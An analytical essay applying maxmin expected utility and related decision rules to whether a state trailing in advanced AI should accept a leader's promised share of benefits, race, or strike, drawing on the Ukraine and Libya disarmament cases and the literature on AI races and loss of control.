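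Researchers who have thought hard about the military question give very different answers. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates that a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter who had spent part of the year investigating the same question put the likelihood below 10 per cent. Ellsberg listed such conflicts of opinion as a source of ambiguity.

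More data may not settle the matter soon. Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is too early to assess empirically how AI affects the risk of nuclear war, because armed forces have barely begun to integrate AI into their nuclear systems. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing measurements of AI are imprecise.

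In Sytsma's economic model, one parameter describes how a technological lead changes when the model's other forces are left out. Sytsma lets it vary from −0.30, at which the gap shrinks by about a quarter each year, to 0.50, at which it grows by about 65 per cent. This range is so wide that it leaves open whether the follower tends to catch up or fall further behind. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from such ranges. The fraction that ended in dominance depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not the probability of dominance.

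### Which probabilities to admit

To apply maxmin expected utility, a follower has to decide which probabilities belong in the set $C$. The lowest value of $q$ that the set allows is $q_{\min}$. If the follower includes every probability of betrayal, up to and including certainty, $q_{\min}$ is zero. This follows from the choice of set, so it would be true for any leader, however trustworthy.

Fearon calls a similar move in arguments about AI "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Each time someone proposes a defence, someone else imagines an AI that can defeat it. Fearon argues that if arguments can assume any physically possible capability, the only rational policy is to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

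A follower can take every conceivable betrayal seriously without treating certain betrayal as an admissible forecast. One method, which statisticians call $\varepsilon$-contamination, starts with a best estimate $q_0$ and gives a weight $\varepsilon$ to the possibility that the reasoning behind it is worthless. In that case anything could happen, including certain betrayal. The lowest admissible probability is then

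$$q_{\min}=(1-\varepsilon)\,q_0.$$

With a best estimate of 0.8, $q_{\min}$ is 0.72 if the weight $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent and 0.4 if it is 50 per cent. It reaches zero only if the follower gives its own estimate no weight. The method doesn't determine $\varepsilon$, but it requires the follower to state how much it distrusts its estimate, so others can challenge the number.

Evidence about what the leader can do may narrow the range more than evidence about what it wants. Patell and Guest list three things of which a rival may be unsure: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If a nuclear-armed follower can be subordinated only by a leader with such an advantage, the chance of subordination is

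$$P(\text{subordination})=P(\text{advantage})\times P(\text{leader uses it}\mid\text{advantage}).$$

Suppose the follower puts the chance that the leader gains an advantage between 10 and 50 per cent, and knows nothing about the leader's future intentions. The chance that the leader would abuse its advantage could then be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the chance of subordination is at most 50 per cent. If good evidence that submarines will stay hidden lowered the upper estimate of an advantage to 10 per cent, the chance of subordination would be at most 10 per cent, even if the leader were sure to abuse its power.

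Useful evidence of this kind would include tests of submarine detection and missile defence, the size of the leader's lead, and how quickly rivals have copied earlier advances. None of it would put the same limit on expropriation, because a leader doesn't need a decisive advantage to stop sharing the benefits. So the follower may have a narrow range for subordination but still have a wide one for $q$.

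### Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

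Russia clearly broke its promise nearly 20 years after making it, so a long record of compliance did not make Ukraine safe. The breach also grew more severe. In 2014 Russia took territory but left Ukraine self-governing. In 2022 it tried to capture Kyiv, which would probably have subordinated Ukraine.

The case is weaker evidence about promises that carry penalties, because the memorandum had none. American negotiators offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees" to avoid implying that the United States would send troops. The signatories promised to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council if it faced nuclear aggression, but Russia has a veto there. It is also unclear whether Ukraine gave up a working deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to take control of the weapons, probably under heavy pressure from Russia and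 the West.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. In 2011, while Gaddafi's forces were attacking an uprising, NATO countries began an air campaign that helped the rebels win. The rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October.

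Gaddafi complained that the rewards for disarming were too small, but Libya did receive much of what it had been offered, and the regime still fell. A follower can therefore receive much of what it was promised and still lose power. By 2011 the United States and Britain had new leaders, who were responding to a revolt that nobody had foreseen in 2003. A promise made years earlier may not survive such a change in aims.

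Whether they broke a promise is less clear than in Ukraine. The 2003 agreement included no public guarantee that Gaddafi would stay in power, and the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians. Libya had also been years away from a nuclear weapon, so nobody knows whether it would have had one by 2011 if it had kept trying. North Korea's government, however, said that the West had talked Libya into disarming in order to attack it.

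These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often such promises fail. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in return for assurances like Ukraine's in 1994, and Russia has not invaded either of them. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a method for turning a short record like this into a range for $q$, the probability that a promise is kept. It adds two imaginary cases, counting both as broken for the lower limit and both as kept for the upper one. With two of the three promises kept, $q$ lies between 2/5 and 4/5. Ten more kept promises, with no further breaches, would raise the lower limit only to 4/5. The method also assumes that the next promise resembles the earlier ones, and none of those came from a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

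## When doubt about the promise turns the rule against settlement

Suppose the follower judges the leader by the record of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and puts the chance of a kept promise at 2/5 or more. If a broken promise means subordination, settling has a worst-case value of 2/5 of 90, or 36. Racing has a worst-case value of 30, so the follower should settle under maxmin expected utility. If the follower can't rule out a chance of only 1/4, the worst-case value of settling falls to 22.5, below that of racing. The rule favors racing once the lowest chance the follower can't rule out is under 1/3. That threshold depends on the value of the follower's alternatives to settling.

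### The break-even probability

Write $k$ for the utility of a kept share and $b$ for the utility of a broken promise. If the leader keeps its promise with probability $q$, settling has an expected utility of

$$qk+(1-q)b=b+q(k-b).$$

This rises with $q$ as long as a kept promise is better than a broken one, so the least favourable admissible probability is $q_{\min}$, and the worst-case value of settling is $b+q_{\min}(k-b)$. Let $V$ be the worst-case value of some alternative. The alternative beats settling when

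$$q_{\min}<q^*=\frac{V-b}{k-b}.$$

With $k=90$, $b=0$ and racing worth 30, the threshold $q^*$ is 1/3. The leader's trustworthiness affects the choice only when the alternative is worth more than a broken promise but less than a kept share. Below that range settling is always better, and above it the alternative is always better.

A worse betrayal seems to call for a much higher threshold, and it does if racing stays at 30. If a broken promise brought destruction, at −100, $q^*$ would rise to 0.68. If it cost the follower only its payments, leaving it at 40, settling would win even if the leader was sure to cheat. But whatever makes a broken promise milder or harsher usually does the same to a lost race. A nuclear deterrent that keeps a cheated follower self-governing would presumably also protect a follower that had raced and lost. Racing would then be worth 40 + (0.3 × 60) = 58, and the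 threshold would be 0.36. If both failures ended in destruction, it would be 0.32. In general, when a lost race and a broken promise are equally bad and $p_{\min}$ is the follower's lowest admissible chance of winning,

$$q^*=p_{\min}\,\frac{100-b}{k-b}.$$

When $k$ is 90, the fraction stays close to 1 for any plausible $b$. So the follower can largely ignore how bad failure would be, and compare its lowest chance of winning the race with its lowest chance of receiving its promised share.

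These figures are invented for illustration. A limited search found no published work that applies maxmin expected utility to exactly this choice, though several works apply ordinary expected utility to something close. Patell and Guest's condition for refraining from conflict is a special case of the formula above. If a kept promise is worth 0, domination −20 and a preventive conflict −1, $q^*$ is 95 per cent, which matches the 5 per cent limit on betrayal that their condition would give. Their condition uses a single probability, whereas maxmin expected utility uses the lowest in a set.

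The value of the kept share matters more than the value of a broken promise. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that tamper-resistant AI chips would help to enforce. They assume that winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as cooperation, and that losing is worth nothing. They consider 1.5 a reasonable middle figure. The ratio would be close to 1 for a state content with what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. On the scale used here, a ratio of 1.5 makes the kept share worth 67, and a ratio of 2 makes it worth 50. The table gives the threshold for each value, assuming that a broken promise and a lost race both mean subordination.

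| Lowest chance of winning the race | Share worth 90 | Share worth 67 | Share worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A follower that is far behind should accept a fairly dubious promise because it has little to give up, while one that is nearly level needs much more assurance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reaches a similar result by different reasoning. In its model, racing is the only stable outcome under some conditions, mostly when two states are close to level, because each fears its rival's first-mover advantage more than it fears a catastrophe.

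Aarne and Petrie assume that a state is certain to receive the benefits of cooperation as long as it complies. If a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, they find that a state should keep to the agreement unless breaking it first would give it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If the state thought it had only a 50 per cent chance of receiving those benefits, and would otherwise get nothing, the threshold would fall to 37 per cent.

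A follower with a $q_{\min}$ of zero should race if it is sure it has any chance of winning. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the loser gets approximately nothing, and finds that a slim chance of coming first is then better than the certainty of coming second. Tan also finds that a large enough share for the loser removes the pressure to rush. This works if the loser expects to receive the share. A follower using maxmin expected utility would multiply the share's value by $q_{\min}$ before deciding whether it was large enough.

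### When caution favours the race

A follower can think the leader will probably keep its promise and still race under the cautious rule. Suppose the follower puts the chance of a kept promise between 0.25 and 0.9, with a best estimate of 0.6, and its own chance of winning a race between 0.3 and 0.6, with a best estimate of 0.45. On its best estimates, settling is worth 54 and racing 45, so it would settle under ordinary expected utility. On the lowest probabilities, settling is worth 22.5 and racing 30, so it would race under maxmin expected utility.

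A doubtful promise gives the follower 90 in some states of the world and 0 in others, so greater aversion to ambiguity can turn the follower against it, which could not happen with a guaranteed share.

However, doubt reverses the choice only if the follower discounts its estimate of the leader's honesty more than its estimate of its own chances. If it discounts both by the same fraction, because it thinks its reasoning is equally likely to be worthless in each case, settling stays ahead as long as it gives its estimates any weight. A one-third discount turns 54 and 45 into 36 and 30, and a 90 per cent discount turns them into 5.4 and 4.5. The choice reversed in the example because the follower discounted its estimate of the leader's honesty by 58 per cent and its estimate of its own chances by only 33 per cent.

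Someone who argues for racing on grounds of caution therefore has to explain why the leader's intentions are so much more uncertain than the outcome of the race. This view has some merit, because a government can inspect its own laboratories but can't know what a foreign cabinet will intend ten years from now. But, as Drexler pointed out, nobody can be confident about the odds of an AI race either.

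The uneven discount may also have a psychological cause. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Xia, 2020) cites experiments by Heath and Tversky in which people sought out ambiguous bets when they felt knowledgeable or competent. A government proud of its engineers might likewise be optimistic about the race but pessimistic about the promise, and describe that judgment as prudent.

Xia also discusses a less extreme rule, which takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utilities. In the example, the expected utility of settling ranges from 22.5 to 81, and that of racing from 30 to 60. Under this rule, doubt about the promise justifies racing only if the follower is very pessimistic, giving the lowest value more than about 74 per cent of the weight.

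### Adding a strike

Now let the follower attack the leader's AI programme. Suppose it puts the chance of success between 0.5 and 0.8. Success stops the programme and leaves the follower roughly where it is today, at 40, with neither the leader's share nor dominance. Failure leaves it at $w$. As long as failure is worse than success, the least favourable probability is 0.5, and the worst-case value of striking is

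$$(0.5\times 40)+0.5w=20+\frac{w}{2}.$$

| Utility of a failed strike ($w$) | Worst-case value of striking | Against settling | Against racing (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −5 | Never better | Worse |
| 0 | 20 | Better if $q_{\min}$ is below 2/9 | Worse |
| 30 | 35 | Better if $q_{\min}$ is below 0.39 | Better |

If a failed strike is worth −50, halfway between subordination and destruction, striking can't beat settling even if the leader is certain to break its promise, because a broken promise is worth 0 and the strike is worth less. If a failed strike is worth 0, the same as subordination, a very distrustful follower would prefer striking to settling, but it would do better still by racing.

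Striking ranks first only when $w$ is above 20, so the follower in this example has to judge that losing a war it started would leave it about halfway between subordination and its present position. That is hard to believe of a failed attack on a country that is about to become much more powerful and now has a grievance. It is more plausible for a small act of sabotage that the leader might not trace, or might punish lightly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as much as letting its rival develop superintelligence, which would put $w$ near 0. It adds that a government might persuade itself that it could keep a limited attack from escalating.

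Patell and Guest's model is more favorable to a strike because it assumes that conflict never fails. If an attack can fail, its worst case may include the domination it was meant to prevent.

The result is less reassuring for a follower that is far behind. If its lowest chance of winning a race were 0.1, racing would be worth only 10, and striking would beat racing whenever $w$ was above −20. With $w$ at 0, striking would be the best of the three options if $q_{\min}$ was below 2/9. The followers with most reason to consider an attack are therefore those that cannot trust the leader and have little chance of catching up.

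Ambiguity about the attack itself is a reason not to attack. If the follower couldn't rule out a success rate of 0.2, a strike with $w$ at 0 would be worth 8 instead of 20. *When Does War Transpire*, in Chicago Policy Review, summarises a study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who similarly concluded that ambiguity-averse states stay out of wars whose outcomes are uncertain.

The lower limit of 0.5 may be too generous. Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, defends rules against preventive war partly because people tend to overestimate their own capabilities. Quiggin concedes that a government also doesn't know what will happen if it doesn't attack, but argues that the two kinds of ignorance only appear symmetrical and that the case for caution remains strong.

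### Comparing only the worst outcomes

Pure maximin leaves out all these probabilities. It treats any promise the leader could break as broken and any race the follower could lose as lost. The table shows each option's worst outcome under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Settle | Race | Strike | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken promise and a lost race both mean subordination, and a failed strike is worse | 0 | 0 | −50 | Settle or race (tie) |
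| The same, but a failed strike is better than subordination | 0 | 0 | 30 | Strike |
| Settling first disarms the follower, so a lost race is less bad than a broken promise | 0 | 10 | −50 | Race |
| A lost race leaves the follower facing a vengeful leader, so it is worse than a broken promise | 10 | 0 | −50 | Settle |

The tie in the first row follows from a common view of what states want. Katzke and Futerman describe a "realist" state, which puts its own survival above all else and regards both human extinction and being at a rival's total mercy as worst cases. In their example, the United States believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will develop it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so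 it goes ahead because 10 per cent is the lower risk. Pure maximin can't choose between the options this way, because it compares only their worst outcomes, which are equally bad.

One way to break ties is to compare best outcomes, as the rule in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) does. Here it would favour racing, because dominance is worth 100 and a share under a kept promise is worth 90. But it is hard to see why a follower worried enough to use pure maximin should choose based on a small difference between two very good outcomes.

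The third row gives the strongest argument for racing. A follower that races and loses may still have laboratories, trained engineers, chips and AI systems only somewhat behind the leader's. It can use them to bargain or to copy what the leader did. A follower that has held back for years may have none of these when the payments stop. Under pure maximin, even a small difference is enough, so a lost race worth 1 is as decisive as one worth 10. The effect is smaller under maxmin expected utility. If a lost race is worth 10, racing has a worst-case value of 37, and the threshold for settling rises from 0.33 to 0.41.

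Prior disarmament is therefore a separate objection to settlement from the leader's dishonesty, and it has a separate remedy, since the follower could hold back in ways it can quickly reverse. The effect can also go the other way, as in the fourth row. A leader might treat a former partner better than a defeated rival. If a broken promise were worth 10 and a lost race 0, the threshold would fall to 0.25.

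Under pure maximin, the follower should strike whenever $w$ is above the worst outcomes of settling and racing, which in the first two rows means above 0. The strike's chance of success makes no difference. The follower should strike if $w$ is 1, even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but not if $w$ is −1, even with a 999 in 1,000 chance.

If the follower counts every conceivable outcome as possible, settling, racing and attacking all tie under the worst-case rule, because each could end in destruction. The leader might lose control of its AI during a settlement, the follower might lose control of its own in a race, and an attack might start a nuclear war. Aarne and Petrie at first give a lost race and a shared catastrophe the same value, but concede that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. That preference breaks the tie only if destruction is impossible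 under at least one option.

Similarly, in Tan's model, a catastrophe that would hit everyone equally does not affect the decision about when to deploy, because the loser of the race bears the same risk as the winner. Under pure maximin, such a catastrophe does not affect the choice even if one option makes it a hundred times more likely than another.

### A separate forecast for each option

The rule assumes the worst about each option separately. Bariletto and colleagues compare this to a game against a malignant Nature that moves after seeing the decision-maker's choice. Xia pictures the decision-maker as having one self that dreads uncertainty and picks the probability that makes the chosen option look worst.

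Judging each option separately by its worst case is harmless if the chance of a kept promise and the chance of winning a race are unrelated. A single forecast, with both chances at their lowest, then gives every option's worst-case value. Problems arise when a forecast that makes one option look worse makes another look better. Suppose a leader that is far ahead feels safe and shares freely, while a leader that is barely ahead stops paying because it fears the money will finance a rival programme.

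| Forecast | Chance of a kept promise | Chance of winning a race | Value of settling | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is far ahead | 0.9 | 0.3 | 81 | 30 |
| The leader is barely ahead | 0.25 | 0.6 | 22.5 | 60 |

Under maxmin expected utility, the follower races, because its worst expected payoff is 30 from racing and 22.5 from settling. But these worst cases come from incompatible forecasts. Racing yields 30 if the leader is far ahead, which is 51 points less than settling would yield, while settling yields 22.5 if the leader is barely ahead, which is 37.5 points less than racing would. A follower that thought the two forecasts equally likely would settle, because its expected payoff would be about 52 from settling and 45 from racing.

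Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, made a related complaint in a 1951 review of Wald's work. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that Savage thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst states, and proposed comparing options by how far each could fall short of the best one available. This rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the example it favours settling, whose largest shortfall is 37.5, compared with 51 for the alternative.

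Critics also doubt that avoiding ambiguity is rational. The economist Nehring reports that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) found existing theories unable to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity. Nehring agrees and proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness by choosing an option that works reasonably well whichever forecast is right. On this view, what counts as a good choice legitimately depends on the context.

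The rule has a reasonable defence. It never picks an option that is worse than some other option under every admissible forecast. Assuming the worst for each option separately also makes more sense against an opponent than against the weather, because the leader moves after the follower has chosen and can cheat if the follower disarms or race harder if it races. The link between the two probabilities could also go the other way. An insecure leader may keep sharing the benefits as a precaution, in which case the leader's being far ahead is bad for both options and one forecast gives both worst cases.

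Where the link does run as in the table, the worst-case rule favours a mix of settling and racing over either alone. If the follower settled with probability one third and raced with probability two thirds, its expected utility would be about 47 whichever forecast was right, which is better than the worst case of either settling or racing. Governments are unlikely to choose by lot, but a settlement that let the follower keep part of its research programme could be a similar hedge. The follower would do well if the leader kept its promise and tolerably if it didn't.

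### The argument for preventive action

The argument for racing or attacking has six premises, and each depends on different evidence. Showing that the leader can't be trusted establishes only one of them.

1. The follower should choose the option with the highest worst-case value. The objections from Savage and Nehring count against this, and so might the experience of governments that have justified wars in this way before.

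2. The follower can't rule out a low probability that the leader will keep its promise. Powell gives a reason to believe this when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. Evidence that outside enforcement, payment in advance or technical safeguards would bind the leader counts against it.

3. A broken promise would mean subordination or something equally bad. This depends on what the follower still has when the payments stop, including its nuclear deterrent, its allies and its ability to restart AI research.

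4. Racing or striking has a higher worst-case value than settling. For a race, the relevant evidence is the follower's chance of winning, what it would keep if it lost, and the risk of losing control of its own AI. For a strike, it is whether an attack could stop the leader's programme for long and what the leader would do in return. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, think it unclear whether cyberattacks would do the job.

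5. The follower has no better option, such as a settlement with stronger safeguards or one that lets it keep some AI capability in reserve. Any workable way of making the promise harder to break weakens this premise as well as the second.

6. The follower is entitled to impose the resulting dangers on other people. The calculation counts only the follower's utility, so the leader's citizens and everyone else who might die in a war or an AI accident have no weight in it. Even if the first five premises were true, they would show only that preventive action was prudent for the follower, and a preventive war needs more justification than that.

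## Whether racing protects against a broken promise

A follower that wins the race doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise, and one that comes a close second may still be strong enough to bargain. But the worst-case value of racing has been 30 so far only because losing was the sole danger in the example. A race can also end in war or in an AI system that nobody controls.

### The case for racing

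Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, on the website Situational Awareness, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. AI might compress the military progress of the twentieth century into less than a decade, so a country two years behind could be like an army with horses and rifles facing tanks. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* makes an economic argument that if China were the first to develop AI that transforms its economy, the gap between Chinese and American output could grow exponentially, weakening American deterrence. If either argument is right, a trailing country that holds back for a few years might never again be able to insist on its share of AI's benefits.

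Racing can also benefit a follower that doesn't expect to win, because the follower keeps the laboratories it would need to copy the leader. According to an article in Lawfare, rivals rapidly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors.

The case for racing is about as strong as it can be if coming second leaves the follower self-governing and about as rich as it is today, worth 40, while a broken promise after years of holding back means subordination, worth 0. Racing is then worth 58, as it was for a follower whose nuclear deterrent protected it after a lost race. The follower should settle only if the lowest chance of a kept promise is at least 0.64, nearly twice the earlier threshold of 1/3.

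The value of 100 for winning may be too high, though. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* describes the choice facing a country that reaches human-level AI a year or two before its rival. If it lets the rival catch up, it will soon have to bargain again. To keep its dominance, it has to stop the rival from catching up, and the rival may have nuclear weapons.

### How the reasons for racing count against it

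Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions behind the case for racing, and argue that they make a race self-defeating. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. The advantage also has to arrive suddenly, because if it came gradually, other states would keep pace, or see it coming and interfere.

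A state that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has good reason to attack before the rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The racing state might hide its project, but the energy, equipment and researchers involved would probably give it away. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, which requires a race so close that neither side can spare anything for safety. Better security would stop the rival from keeping pace by stealing the research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

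The same assumptions raise the danger of losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. A sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a far more capable system.

Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it an enormous advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman make this point about American democracy, but it applies to any follower. If a follower won the race, its citizens would depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the project instead of on another country's promise.

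The argument works only against people who hold both assumptions. It also favours an agreement in which both sides hold back, which isn't quite what the follower has been offered. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. In a settlement, however, the leader may carry on building, which puts the follower closer to the position of the state that gets 0.

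Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden leap. They warn of three dangers: being overtaken, war, and loss of control. At most one side can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. War becomes more likely because AI leaves less time to decide in a crisis, and because a weaker nuclear state that is losing ground may be tempted to automate its launch decisions. Since AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides might go to war expecting to win. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

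As for control, safe AI is slower and harder to build than unsafe AI, so a developer that ignores safety may well finish first. A race also takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the two sides to work on safety together.

### What a loss of control does to the example

Suppose the follower can't rule out a 0.2 chance that a race ends with nobody in control of the AI, and values that outcome at −100, the same as destruction. In the original example, the worst-case value of racing becomes

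$$(0.8\times 30)+(0.2\times -100)=4.$$

If settling carries no such danger, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 4/90, or about 0.04, and the follower should accept almost any promise. If the follower couldn't rule out a 0.24 chance of disaster, racing would be worth less than 0, and the follower should settle even if the leader was certain to cheat. The same would be true of a 0.2 chance of losing control combined with a 0.04 chance of an equally destructive war.

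In the more favourable case, where second place is worth 40, the value of racing also falls, from 58 to about 26, and the threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.29.

The 0.2 is an assumption, but a plausible one for a worst case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a model published in May 2026, uses 15 per cent as its ordinary estimate of the risk of catastrophe if a state races. It cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such surveys record opinions about something that has never happened. The figure is therefore ambiguous, so a cautious follower has reason to use the upper end.

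### If the leader keeps building

Advocates of racing have a good reply, which is that a settlement in which only the follower holds back doesn't stop the leader from building the AI, and the follower would suffer from a loss of control whoever built it. If the follower can't rule out a chance $r$ of a loss of control under a settlement, settling has a worst-case value of $90q_{\min}(1-r)-100r$. The table shows how high $q_{\min}$ must be for this to match the value of 4 from racing.

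| Highest chance of losing control under the settlement | Threshold for settling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 |

When the danger is the same under both options, it doesn't affect the follower's choice between them, so the threshold returns to 1/3. Both options are still much worse for the follower than they were at the start.

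The same cancellation explains the race in Tan's model, in which two states compete to deploy an AI worth $V$ to the winner. Deployment costs $I$ and is safe with probability $\pi$. If it isn't safe, both states lose $D$. Suppose the loser gets nothing from a safe deployment, $V$ is 100, $I$ is 10, $\pi$ is 0.8 and $D$ is 500. A state that deploys first expects (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 500) − 10 = −30. If it lets its rival deploy, it expects −(0.2 × 500) = −100. Each state therefore tries to deploy first, even though it expects a loss from doing so.

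Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 12.5, above which deploying first is better than coming second, to 137.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range in which racing leads to a loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits keeps the peace, so a bigger catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait.

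A share for the loser can close the region, but in this example it has to be about 48 per cent of the prize. A state promised half the prize would need to be 95 per cent sure of receiving it. This test is much stricter than 1/3, largely because Tan treats utility as proportional to wealth. With logarithmic utility, a much smaller or less certain share would be enough.

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying just as soon, and just as carelessly, whatever the other state does. That may be wrong when the state deciding whether to race is the follower, because a leader with nobody close behind it can slow down without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues discuss Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should build a "healthy lead" so that it can give up part of the lead to work on safety when superintelligence is near. Aschenbrenner was arguing for racing, but a follower that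 holds back gives the leader such a lead without a race.

The leader might not use it that way. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. A company leading its country's industry may also have domestic competitors close behind, and those competitors won't slow down just because a foreign government has. A settlement would probably lower the danger, but not to zero, which would put the threshold between 0.04 and 1/3. The threshold would be nearer 0.04 if the leader also agreed to limit its own pace.

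The bottom row of the table describes a follower that thinks its own AI would be safer than the leader's. Tan calls the resulting pressure to race the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the follower valued a loss of control at −1,000 instead of −100, a race with a 0.2 chance of it would be worth −176. Settling would be better than racing if it lowered that chance to 0.17, even if the leader were certain to break its promise, and worse if it raised the chance to 0.25, even if the leader were certain to keep it. The follower's decision here depends little on whether the leader would keep its promise. A follower should be suspicious when it concludes that its own AI would be safer, since leaders of several AI companies have justified their haste by claiming to be safer than their competitors.

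### When both sides can hold back

Whether the leader would slow down depends on its own incentives. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, examine when neither of two countries would gain by speeding up. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop general AI receives $A$ and the second receives $B$. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$. Two countries going at the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a chance $x$ of less than a half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

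$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

The left-hand side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. With $A$ at 100, $B$ at 0 and $x$ at 0.3, it is 20, so restraint can last only if the shared cost is above 20. If a reliable promise made second place worth 90 and first place were still worth 100, the gain would fall to 2. If the promise had only a 50 per cent chance of being kept, the gain would be 11. A doubtful promise therefore also reduces how dangerous acceleration has to be before both sides prefer to avoid it, though by less than a firm one.

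When the cost $c$ is high enough, restraint by both countries is stable, but so is acceleration by both. Once one has accelerated, the other bears $c$ whatever it does and might as well accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic, since two countries racing could be more dangerous than one. Their model differs from Tan's mainly in timing, because they let both countries avoid the danger by choosing restraint at the outset, whereas Tan starts with a race already under way.

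In a version with many rounds, countries can hold back even when accelerating would be the better choice in a single round, because they also benefit from AI before general AI arrives. If accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 5 when general AI arrived, but steady development earned 1 more in every round before that, neither country would accelerate as long as the chance of arrival in each round was below 1 in 6. Countries have less reason to hold back as general AI gets closer.

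Uncertainty about the race can also help. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a state that races gains speed but accepts the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The table covers two equally capable states when the loser of a safe race gets nothing. The last two columns show how bad a loss of control must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for a state to prefer pausing.

| Uncertainty about the race | Chance of winning by racing against a paused rival | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
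|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 per cent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Moderate | 68 per cent | 0.8 | 2.2 |

With more uncertainty, speed gives a state less of an advantage, so it has less reason to accept the danger. On the scale used for the follower, a loss of control at −100 corresponds to a multiple of 1. Both states would race under low uncertainty, but under moderate uncertainty each would pause if it expected the other to, so the main obstacle to a pause is a lack of trust.

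The states in the model know the odds, so this uncertainty is risk rather than ambiguity. If a follower didn't know how much its speed would help, it would evaluate racing under maxmin expected utility as if speed helped very little. That would probably strengthen the case for pausing.

In the same model, a state that has fallen behind is more tempted to race than the one in front. This differs from the earlier result, that a follower far behind should accept even a dubious promise, because that follower is offered a share, whereas a state that pauses and loses in this version gets nothing. If second place were worth 90 per cent of first, both states would prefer to pause when the other did, no matter how mild a loss of control was.

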